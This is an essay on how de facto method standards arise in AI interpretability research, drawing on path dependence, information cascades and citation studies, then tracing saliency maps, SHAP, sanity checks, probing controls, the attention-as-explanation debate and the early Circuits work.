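# How informal method standards form in interpretability research

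## What a de facto method standard is and how one can form

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained model. Today's language models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose settings come from training on examples rather than from a person's design. An engineer can print every number in such a network and still not know why it refused one request and answered another. Interpretability researchers look for the reason in the intermediate steps of the network's calculations.

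When a network processes an input, each of its components produces a number or a list of numbers called its activation. A neuron is a single hidden unit of the network. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as a text being in French, though researchers dispute the exact definition. To find out whether a component matters, researchers ablate it, which means removing it or overwriting its activation, and observe how the model's behaviour changes. The result means little without a baseline, which is a simpler method or a random control that a new method should beat.

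*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) expresses this kind of test as a subtraction. If m is some measure of the model's output on an input x, and a component z has the natural value z₁ but is then forced to another value z₂, the component's effect is m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)). The formula doesn't specify z₂, so researchers have to choose it. They use zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from a different input, and these choices may lead to different conclusions. A newcomer will probably use whichever one the last paper used, and method standards grow out of small choices like this.

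The same survey finds that most studies devise their own evaluations and share no theoretical foundations. Yet some techniques have at times been almost obligatory, such as SHAP, which scores how much each input contributed to an output, and the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features.

### Formal standards, de facto standards and four signs

A de facto standard is a method that researchers, reviewers and tool developers expect people to use, although no recognised body has approved it. Its adoption is never announced, and nobody has the authority to retire it. A formal standard, by contrast, is a method or requirement that a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has set out in a dated text and approved, and that a committee can withdraw.

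No document defines a de facto standard, so one has to recognise it by how people behave. Papers use the method without justifying the choice, reviewers ask for it when a paper leaves it out, courses teach it first, and software makes it the default. These signs can be checked in methods sections, published reviews, syllabuses and source code. A software default is the easiest to verify but the weakest evidence, because a single maintainer can set it. A reviewer's request is stronger evidence because it discourages researchers from using another method.

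A bad method can show all four signs, and so can a good one. Whether to worry depends on how the method got there.

### Lock-in and copying

The best-known account comes from economic history. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls a sequence of changes path-dependent when events far in the past, including chance ones, can have an important influence on its outcome. His example is the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine to stop the typebars from jamming, and mechanics at Remington nearly finished the QWERTY layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, there cannot have been many more than 5,000 such machines in the United States. Rivals had arguably better layouts. The "Ideal" keyboard's home row had ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words.

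Touch typing then appeared in the late 1880s, and its inventors fitted it to Remington's layout from the start. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and learners chose the layout for which machines were available. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as better engineering was removing the reason for it. David names three conditions for this kind of lock-in. The parts of the system have to match, as a keyboard has to match the layout a typist has memorized. The system gets cheaper for each user as more people use it. And the investment is hard to undo. Retraining typists cost more than changing keyboards, so manufacturers built machines with the layout typists already knew.

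In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) generalized the mechanism to any technologies that improve as they gain adopters. Puffert reproduces his payoffs in the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*. In the first case, some adopters initially get a payoff of 10 from technique A and 8 from technique B, and the rest get the reverse. Every ten adoptions of a technique add 1 to its payoff. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, its lead outweighs anyone's initial preference, and all newcomers choose A. In the second case, A starts at 10 for everyone and B at 4, but every ten adoptions add 1 to A's payoff and 3 to B's. Each newcomer chooses A, because nobody has a reason to be the first to choose B. After 90 adoptions, A's payoff is 19, whereas B's would have been 31 after the same number.

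The analogy with research is decent but not exact. A doctoral student who has learned one toolkit, and whose lab has built its code around it, is in something like the typist's position, but a researcher can probably learn a new method in weeks. The second case seems to fit research better, because a promising technique that needs fifty people to work on it before it is usable may never attract the first five.

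Copying can produce uniformity even when nobody benefits from making the same choice as others. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an information cascade as a situation in which it is optimal for a person who has seen what others chose to do the same "without regard to his own information". The people in the model reason correctly and have no desire to conform, but they still end up ignoring what they know.

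Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to adopt a new method, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer with probability 0.7, and sees what earlier researchers chose but not what their tests showed. The first follows her test. If she adopts, the second adopts if his test is also favourable, and flips a coin if it isn't, because the evidence is then balanced. If both adopt, the third should adopt even if her own test is unfavourable, because two adoptions are stronger evidence than one test. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about her test, so the fourth researcher and everyone after are in the same position and should adopt too. If the first two had split, their choices would have cancelled out and the third would have followed her own test.

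The arithmetic is short. The first two both choose rightly with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595, both choose wrongly with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195, and split with probability 0.21. A split restarts the process, so the chance that the field finally settles on the wrong method is 0.195 / (1 − 0.21), or about 25%. In general it is

(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

A researcher working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so the field, however large, does only slightly better than one person with one test. The field also settles quickly, since the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.04%.

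If the researchers instead publish their test results and go with the majority, the chance of error with three independent tests is 21.6%, already lower than in a cascade of a thousand researchers. With eleven tests it is about 8%, and with twenty-one it is under 3%. The cascade does worse because its researchers see each other's choices but not the results of each other's tests.

Scientists publish their evidence selectively. A researcher who tries a method for a fortnight, gets nothing and moves on has run a private test that nobody else will hear about, while the papers that used the method are there for everyone to see. Bikhchandani and colleagues extend the model to scientific theories. They expect adoption to depend on the reputation of a theory's early exponents, because few physicists can check the evidence for every major theory. In the model, if the best-informed person chooses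 first, everyone else follows, and the cascade rests on one test. Everyone after the second person is better off if the leader is slightly less accurate than the rest, because the second person then uses their own evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review, stresses that learning from others can also pool information efficiently. Whether it does depends a good deal on what people can see.

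### Packages and citations

Scientists spend much of their working lives looking for projects they can finish, which the examples of keyboards and queues don't capture. Fujimura (1988), in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, studied this search through interviews and observation in American cancer laboratories. The scientists needed "doable" problems that their laboratory could handle, a funder would pay for, and would yield a paper before the grant ran out. In the early 1980s, one package supplied such problems by combining the theory that cancer starts when certain normal genes turn into cancer genes (oncogenes) with a set of techniques for cutting, copying and reading DNA.

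Fujimura calls such a package "a clearly defined set of conventions for action" that spares people guesswork and trial and error. The package succeeded largely because laboratories could easily get the instructions and materials. A laboratory manual of recipes came out in 1982, and suppliers sold the enzymes by mail order. The theory's proponents gave away the molecular probes for finding their genes, and one laboratory employed a full-time technician to make and post them. Fujimura returned to standardised packages in 1992, in a chapter of Pickering's *Science as Practice and Culture*. The theory in such a package can stay loose enough to suit what different laboratories already believe, while the tools work in nearly the same way everywhere, so laboratories that use them come to work in similar ways day to day.

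The US National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects in 1983, worth $5.5 million, and 648 in 1987, worth $103.2 million. Some of that growth may be relabelling, since the category was new in 1983. But by 1984, according to Fujimura, researchers were joining the bandwagon mainly because so many others had. A graduate student recalled his professor's advice as "There's the funding, go for it." Some of the money came from other lines of work. The director of the National Cancer Institute said that chemotherapy research had shrunk by about 30 percent in six years, for what he considered scientific reasons. A package spreads because people can use it, but none of this implies that the theory was wrong.

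Fujimura compares these ready-made problems to what Thomas Kuhn called normal science. Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued in 1962 that scientists mostly work within a paradigm, a shared framework of concepts, methods and standards that defines what counts as legitimate work. As observations that don't fit the paradigm accumulate, the field enters a crisis, and eventually a new paradigm replaces the old one. The blogger elsiejang1, in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, summarises a 2025 essay by the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey, who argues that his field has always had a paradigm because it inherited one from computational neuroscience. This seems to conflict with the "little unity" that Mueller and colleagues found. But both may be right, since researchers may agree on what to look for without agreeing on how to test whether they have found it.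 A method standard is also narrower than a paradigm, and a field can replace a standard while keeping its paradigm.

A de facto standard can also form through citation. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, examined the medical claim that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. He collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the claim and classed each of the 675 citations between them as supportive, neutral or critical.

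Ten of these papers supplied most of the data behind the argument. Four reported data supporting the claim, all from one laboratory, and six reported data that weakened or refuted it. In three of those six, from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected fibres. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, which Greenberg calls citation bias. He also found amplification, in which papers with no data of their own add to the apparent support. The network contained 220,553 supporting chains of citation, 63% of which ran through one review article. The number is so large because chains multiply whenever papers cite papers that cite other papers, so it doesn't measure the amount of evidence. Greenberg uses "invention" to mean, among other things, presenting a guess as a fact. For example, one paper suggested that deposits "may represent early changes",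 and a later paper cited it as establishing that they come first.

People stopped mentioning the critical findings, though nobody had refuted them. When Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged those findings, five of the six neglected papers became authorities.

One claim about one disease cannot show how common this is, but other fields have similar cases. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports the same pattern among 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove lung tumours, where an article that questioned the operation's effectiveness received two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced claims about food and water through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents, looking for citation chains that end in a document that gives no source or never made the claim. All three studies concern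 beliefs about facts. The belief that a method works can also be true or false, and it spreads through citations in the same way.

### The case for merit, and how to tell

A simpler, rival explanation is that people converge on a method because it works. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made this case against David and Arthur. As Puffert reports it, they argued that people who can foresee a better outcome will find ways to coordinate on it, and that whoever owns the better product can profit by pricing it low at first. They also disputed the evidence that the Dvorak keyboard was superior to QWERTY. The experiments behind Dvorak were dubious, and ergonomic studies put its advantage at two to six percent at most. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) grants that the past influences the future and objects only to what it calls the "juicy version", in which people stay stuck with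 choices that no longer make sense. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran a laboratory experiment to look for participants who stuck with an inferior product and found none.

Liebowitz and Margolis make a serious case, but Puffert points out that they never addressed David's mechanism, the typing schools that taught only QWERTY. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts but gave no evidence that any did. Their argument also requires foresight and an owner with something to gain, and research methods often have neither; ablation, for example, has no owner.

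People may also adopt a method on its merits and keep using it out of inertia after the original reason has gone. Similarly, *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) finds that the keyboard layout was about as good a solution as its designers could have reached in 1873, but that the problem it addressed soon went away.

The most direct evidence for telling a cascade from convergence on merit is what adopters knew at the time, since the four signs look the same in both cases. If the method won on merit, people other than its inventors should have compared it against baselines before it became common, and the number of such tests should grow with the number of users. In a cascade, use spreads without more of these tests. Even stronger evidence of a cascade would be researchers who used the method although their own trials of it went badly.

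Geographic differences can also help identify copying. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect cascades to be local and somewhat arbitrary, and give the example of tonsil removal in children. In 1938, some English regions performed the operation at half the national rate and others at three times that rate, and the only factor anyone could identify was medical opinion. If two research communities with the same problem settle on different methods, and each adopts the method its own prominent early user chose, copying is the more likely explanation.

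Standards also end differently depending on how they formed. A cascade reflects only the information of its first few members, so in the model one public result, even one weaker than a single private test, can break it after any number of adoptions. With p = 0.75, the chance that the thousandth person is in the correct cascade rises from 81% with no public results to 98% with an average of ten. Lock-in is harder to break, because people who have spent years on a tool keep using it after bad news. A method that became standard on its merits should give way only to strong evidence against it or a better alternative.

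However, the collapse of a practice is weak evidence that it spread by a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a possible example from a New Mexico village, where the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent two years later. But the corn yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the villagers gave it up because they decided it tasted worse. They could equally have had good reasons of their own both for trying it and for dropping it. We would need to know what each grower had seen and tasted before planting to tell which explanation is right.

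## Heat maps, SHAP, probes and attention maps before 2021

For most of the 2010s, researchers explaining neural networks usually studied image classifiers, and they usually explained them with saliency maps, heat maps that highlight the pixels with the most influence on a prediction. Saliency maps are one kind of attribution method, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field's communities, describes saliency maps as the dominant interpretability method in computer vision at the time.

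Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out the basic recipe. A classifier computes a score S(I) for a class, such as "dog", from an image I. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights would show which pixels mattered. The real function is far more complicated, but close to a particular image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

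Each entry of the gradient w measures how fast the score changes as one pixel changes, and the map shows the size of each entry. A single backward pass through the network produces all the entries, so a map requires very little compute and no extra labels.

Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps in a 2013 competition to locate objects in photographs. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner and 50.0% for their own entry from the year before, which needed training data with the objects' positions marked. That is a good result for a by-product of a classifier, but a map that correctly locates a dog can still misrepresent why the network classified the image as a dog.

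Raw gradient maps look speckled, and much of the later work tried to clean them up. Guided Backprop sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives crisp outlines. Grad-CAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer and gives a coarse blob, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop maps. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies. People who adopted these methods knew mainly that the pictures looked right. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) observed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that Guided Backprop's maps look more appealing than plain gradients, but that there is no clear sense in which they are better.

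### LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, offered an attribution method for any model, whether or not it had gradients. LIME deletes random parts of an input, such as words or patches of an image, and records the model's output for each damaged copy. It then fits a small linear model g to those outputs by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where f is the original model, z a damaged copy, z′ the list of parts left in it, and π a weight that shrinks as the copy gets less like the original. A cap on the number of nonzero coefficients in g keeps the explanation short.

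Ribeiro and colleagues' best example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost always in the atheism group. Nobody would have learned this from the accuracy figure. Ribeiro and colleagues also noted that no set of image patches can explain a model that calls sepia photographs "retro", and that a linear model may fit badly if the model being explained is highly nonlinear even near the input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) added that the procedure involves several sources of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook.

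A year after LIME, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argued that LIME and five other methods were all versions of one thing. Each splits a prediction into a sum of contributions from the features (in this literature, simply the inputs). Lundberg and Lee proved that only one such split has three properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, absent features get nothing, and a feature's score never falls when a change in the model makes it matter more. The split comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Feature i receives

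φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here F is the set of all features, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The formula averages the change in v from adding feature i over all possible orderings of the features.

Suppose a model with two features, A and B, outputs 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with A alone, 0.4 with B alone and 0.9 with both. A raises the output by 0.3 if it is added first and by 0.5 if it is added second, so its score is the average, 0.4. B raises the output by 0.2 or 0.4, so its score is 0.3. The two scores add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

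The output "with neither" needs a definition, because most models can't run on missing inputs. SHAP fills in missing inputs from background data that the user chooses. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its background average. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.01 to an applicant's score for every $1,000 of income, and the applicant earns $60,000. Against a background that averages $40,000, income contributes 0.01 × (60 − 40) = +0.2. Against one that averages $90,000, it contributes −0.3. Changing only the background turns income from a reason for approval into a reason against it. Researchers face the same choice when they ablate a component and must choose a replacement value.

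Correlated features cause another difficulty. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output given the known features, but offer an approximation that treats features as independent. Suppose B is always a copy of A, both are 0 or 1 equally often, and the model outputs A without reading B. When both equal 1, the definition gives A and B 0.25 each, because knowing B means knowing A. The approximation gives A 0.5 and B nothing. Both results are defensible, but as answers to different questions. The uniqueness theorem doesn't determine which to use, since it applies only once v is fixed.

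The first page of the SHAP paper linked to a code repository, and the method needed no access to a model's internals. It also brought rival methods into a single framework. Lundberg and Lee showed, for example, that LIME's regression returns Shapley values when given a particular choice of weights. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), later papers added plots and a version for tree-based models. With its unifying theory and ready-made software, SHAP closely resembles the packages that Fujimura found in cancer laboratories. It is hard to tell how much of its appeal came from the theorem and how much from the convenience of the software. The initial evidence came from the inventors, whose user studies found that SHAP agreed with human intuition better than several alternatives did. But an explanation can agree with intuition without being faithful, which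 means matching what the model actually computes. SHAP has nevertheless lasted long enough for regulators to use it.

### Maps of networks that had learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found a way to test a saliency map's faithfulness without knowing the correct explanation. If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map.

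They did this with two tests. In the first, they took Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers block by block, starting from the output end, in 17 steps. At each step they drew new maps and measured how similar these were to the originals. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels, though it could only guess on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They ran both tests on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

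Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Their maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that involves no model. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. The outline of a bird stayed visible after many steps of randomization, because the method multiplies the gradient by the image itself, but the positive and negative signs were scrambled almost at once. Someone judging by eye could have accepted a map from a network trained on nonsense. The critique came from within the field, and Been Kim, who co-wrote it, had also co-written the SmoothGrad paper the year before.

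Yona and Greenfeld agreed that a method's heat maps should change when a trained network is replaced by a random one, but they doubted the earlier verdicts on which methods passed this check. A picture of a digit contains nothing else, so even a good method may highlight the digit for a random network. They built tasks using images with more than one object, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where the label depended only on the espresso. Guided Backprop highlighted both objects for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. They concluded that the check might be too weak to separate methods.

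In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticised the measurements used in the 2018 check. A common score for the similarity between two maps depends on how their pixels vary together, so a method that outputs pure noise gets an almost perfect result on the check. Gradients are noisy, which may be part of why they passed. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues blurred image regions in order of their supposed importance and tracked the drop in the network's score, Guided Backprop beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients by a wide margin. Several of the researchers had a stake in the result because they had developed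 another method that does badly on the 2018 check, but their argument about noise is mathematical and doesn't depend on who made it.

By then the check was becoming a de facto standard. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that its new method passes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) teaches that any explanation method should pass the check, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) has a section headed "Sanity Check". Running the check is better than judging pictures by eye, but it spread faster than the objections to it, and a pass is weaker evidence than its routine use suggests.

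The methods that failed also stayed in use. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) still describes Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM in a review of techniques for medical images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) is more careful, listing Grad-CAM as widely supported and telling users to run sanity checks, test faithfulness by deleting and inserting pixels, and compare results across hospitals. Grad-CAM passed, but that result doesn't hold everywhere. The survey *xAI-CV* (2025) cites work on chest X-rays in which Grad-CAM and similar methods often fell short on reproducibility or sensitivity to the network's weights.

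*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes another test, in which Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that a map ranked highest and retrained the network. Several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking. Later researchers found that replacing the removed pixels with a fixed value could distort such results. Attribution methods also frequently disagree with each other about the same prediction, a problem that *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions in its subtitle. Without a known right answer, researchers can't settle such disagreements by inspecting the maps more closely. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeat an older criticism by Leavitt and Morcos that heat maps often serve as descriptive aids and don't make claims that a test could refute. Saliency maps are still common in medical imaging in 2026, and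 guidance now recommends that users test them.

### Probes that could learn anything

Researchers who studied language models sometimes borrowed saliency maps but relied more on probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. To test whether a model represents grammar, a researcher records its activations for each word in a text and trains a probe to predict whether the word is a noun, a verb and so on. High accuracy suggests that the model has learned parts of speech but doesn't prove it.

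Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, cast doubt on this conclusion with a baseline. They probed networks trained on several tasks and an untrained network with random weights. When the probe could use all the labelled data, the untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the best trained one on parts of speech. On a harder task with 1,327 grammatical tags, it was 8 points behind.

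A random network still passes on information about which words it received, but in scrambled form. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with enough examples memorised which word combinations went with which tags. Two results support this. When they cut the probe's training data to 1%, its accuracy on the random network fell below its accuracy on every trained network, and below a baseline that gives each word its most common tag. The random network's activations were also better than any trained network's for identifying neighbouring words. So the trained networks had learned some grammar, but probe accuracy alone was not enough to show it.

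Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this worry into a number. For each real task they built a control task, in which every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. "Dog" might be tag 17 throughout. The model can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

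They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with these results for parts of speech:

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe is a tenth of a point more accurate on the real task, but it is nearly as accurate at predicting meaningless labels. Dropout, the most popular way to keep probes simple, didn't reliably help. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse the ranking of two layers. ELMo's first layer had slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0), so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

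Critics soon objected to the design of Hewitt and Liang's control task, but not to the use of a control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the control always gives a word the same tag, even one like "love" that can be a noun or a verb, which makes the task oddly easy and rewards pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that needs less tuning and is built on Hewitt and Liang's released code. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on the control, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper could have omitted the control, but it reported the result and argued that the control's underlying assumption was wrong,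 which suggests that readers had come to expect the control.

Control tasks are still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one using the original recipe, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to activations taken from a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying an activation into another run will work. Activations from early positions work more often than those from late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the control probes were trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls. Selectivity doesn't address a larger limitation of probing,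 which is that a probe can show that information is present in a model's activations but not that the model uses it.

### Is attention an explanation?

Like gradient maps, attention maps spread largely because they took almost no extra work to produce. At each step, an attention layer computes weights for the input words that add up to one, then mixes the words' activations in those proportions. Anyone can print the weights and shade each word by its weight. Many papers presented the darkest words as the reason for the output. Jain and Wallace wrote in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that, as far as they knew, nobody had formally tested that assumption.

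They ran their tests on recurrent networks, the usual language architecture before the transformer. First they compared attention with the gradient and with the effect of deleting each word, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. Attention's correlation with the gradient was about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts about sport. In a simpler network that averages words without mixing in their neighbours, both figures were about 0.65. Then they looked for different attention weights that would give the same prediction, and found them easily. In one negative film review, the original weights favoured the word "waste", but the output stayed at 0.01 with other weights that favoured "was". Randomly shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

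Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the second argument. Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights in a trained model, one review at a time, without changing the rest of the model. A film review has 179 words on average and the output is a single number, so it's unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same output. Finding such weights doesn't show that a model could have been trained to use them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

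Their own tests gave mixed results. Forcing all attention weights to be equal barely changed the F1 score on news articles (from 0.964 to 0.960), so attention could explain little there. On predicting diabetes from hospital notes, it lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706. They then trained whole models to predict like the original while attending to different words, and used the resulting adversarial weights in a simple network that processes each word separately. For diabetes, that network scored 0.753 with the original weights and 0.503 with the adversarial ones, so the original weights evidently carried useful information about which words matter. For anaemia, the two sets of weights did equally well.

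The exchange was quick and partly informal. Wiegreffe and Pinter first made their case in a blog post, and Jain and Wallace revised their paper after the online discussion. The dispute wasn't settled. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) supports Jain and Wallace, based on experiments on whether attention maps help people understand a model. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports a more moderate view, that the answer depends heavily on the task. Jain and Wallace probably had the stronger case about ordinary practice, since an attention map alone isn't good evidence of why a model made a prediction, but Wiegreffe and Pinter were right that the 2019 experiments couldn't rule out attention as an explanation.

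Practice has moved roughly to that position. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that newer work still shows attention patterns as heat maps but more often confirms them by intervening on the model. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why models sometimes use a word that the instructions forbid, and found that attention to the forbidden word was nearly the same in failures and successes (0.011 and 0.012). It cautions that attention weights are only a "routing" signal and don't directly indicate what information a model uses.

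### A workshop, a conference track and a survey

The community that developed these controls was getting its own places to publish. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many researchers who analysed language models had struggled to find an audience. The first BlackboxNLP workshop, in 2018, quickly became one of the most popular workshops at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main body in language research. Zhang and Bowman presented their random-network result there. In 2020 the ACL's annual conference opened a main track called "Interpretability and Analysis".

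A conference track for interpretability changes who reviews a paper. Before the track existed, a probing study could easily go to specialists in translation or parsing. Afterwards, it was more likely to reach a reviewer who knew about random networks and control tasks and could ask for them if they were missing. There is little direct evidence that reviewers made such requests, but the probing literature suggests they did, since even critics of control tasks agreed that probes need controlled baselines.

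Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, measured how large and influential this community had become. They started from every paper at ACL and its sister conference EMNLP from 2018 to 2023 and followed citations in both directions, producing a graph of 185,384 papers. Interpretability and analysis papers at the two conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that had existed throughout. Most citations to them came from outside the track. A randomly chosen 2023 paper from the track had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a random one on machine translation. Mosbach and colleagues used a classifier to guess the subject of papers from other venues, so the share of citations from outside the track is approximate. They also left out BlackboxNLP and the blog posts in which much of the later mechanistic work appeared.

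They also surveyed 138 people in language research, 61% of whom worked on subjects other than interpretability. Only nine said that interpretability had no effect on their work. Probing featured in 24% of the papers that respondents named more than once as influences. Most agreed that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, though not impossible. Respondents who knew the field best were the least impressed by it.

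Among those who answered a question about what was missing, 25% wanted a more unified understanding. Another 10% raised the lack of agreement on reliable methods, which made it unclear how to evaluate the work. Mosbach and colleagues themselves made the explicit call for "standardized, robust methods". They wanted methods that test causes, because correlations might not be faithful to the model, and they expected widely accepted methods to make the field's results easier to trust.

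## The Circuits posts and the case against studying single neurons, 2020 to 2022

By the late 2010s, doubts about saliency maps had put some machine-learning researchers off interpretability altogether. Chris Olah later recalled that, shortly before he left Google Brain, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah called his own work mechanistic interpretability, hoping the name would persuade such people to look again. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who collected his recollections, trace the term's first public use to the Circuits thread, a series of web articles that Olah's team at OpenAI began in 2020. Olah wanted to explain how a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, carry out an algorithm, rather than score pixels as saliency maps do.

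### Ten thousand neurons

The Circuits thread ran from March 2020 to April 2021 in Distill, an online machine-learning journal known for its interactive diagrams. It concentrated on InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons, which according to Distill was few enough for a group to go through one by one. The people who made the case against studying single neurons had started by studying them. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) described the plan as first understanding all the neurons correctly, then understanding the weights that connect them.

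In the opening article, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims. The first was that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The second was that the weights joining features form circuits that people can understand, and the third was that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They called these claims "deliberately speculative" and had only anecdotal evidence for the third. They pointed out that Theodor Schwann had made three claims about cells in 1839, and that his third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

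Olah and colleagues had much stronger evidence for some individual features. Some early neurons in InceptionV1 seem to detect curves at particular angles. The researchers generated images to excite these neurons and got curves. They looked at the photographs that excited the neurons most, tested the neurons on artificial curves, and rotated pictures until one neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle started. They also worked out from the weights how the neurons detect curves, and checked that later neurons used the result to find circles and spirals. Finally, they set the weights by hand according to their explanation, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the learned ones. Such an explanation predicts the effect of editing a weight, so an experiment can refute it.

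*Zoom In* compared interpretability to what Kuhn called a field without a paradigm, since researchers agreed neither on what to study nor on how to evaluate results. It left evaluation unsettled, but its glossary gave researchers words for what to study, including "circuit", "polysemantic" and "motif" (a pattern that recurs across circuits). Five years later, *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of the field by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), still called features the fundamental unit, defined circuits as features linked by weights, and used "motif" in the same sense. Teaching material also passed on the vocabulary. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda complained that the jargon was scattered across papers and tried to provide a canonical source for it.

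### Publishing without a journal

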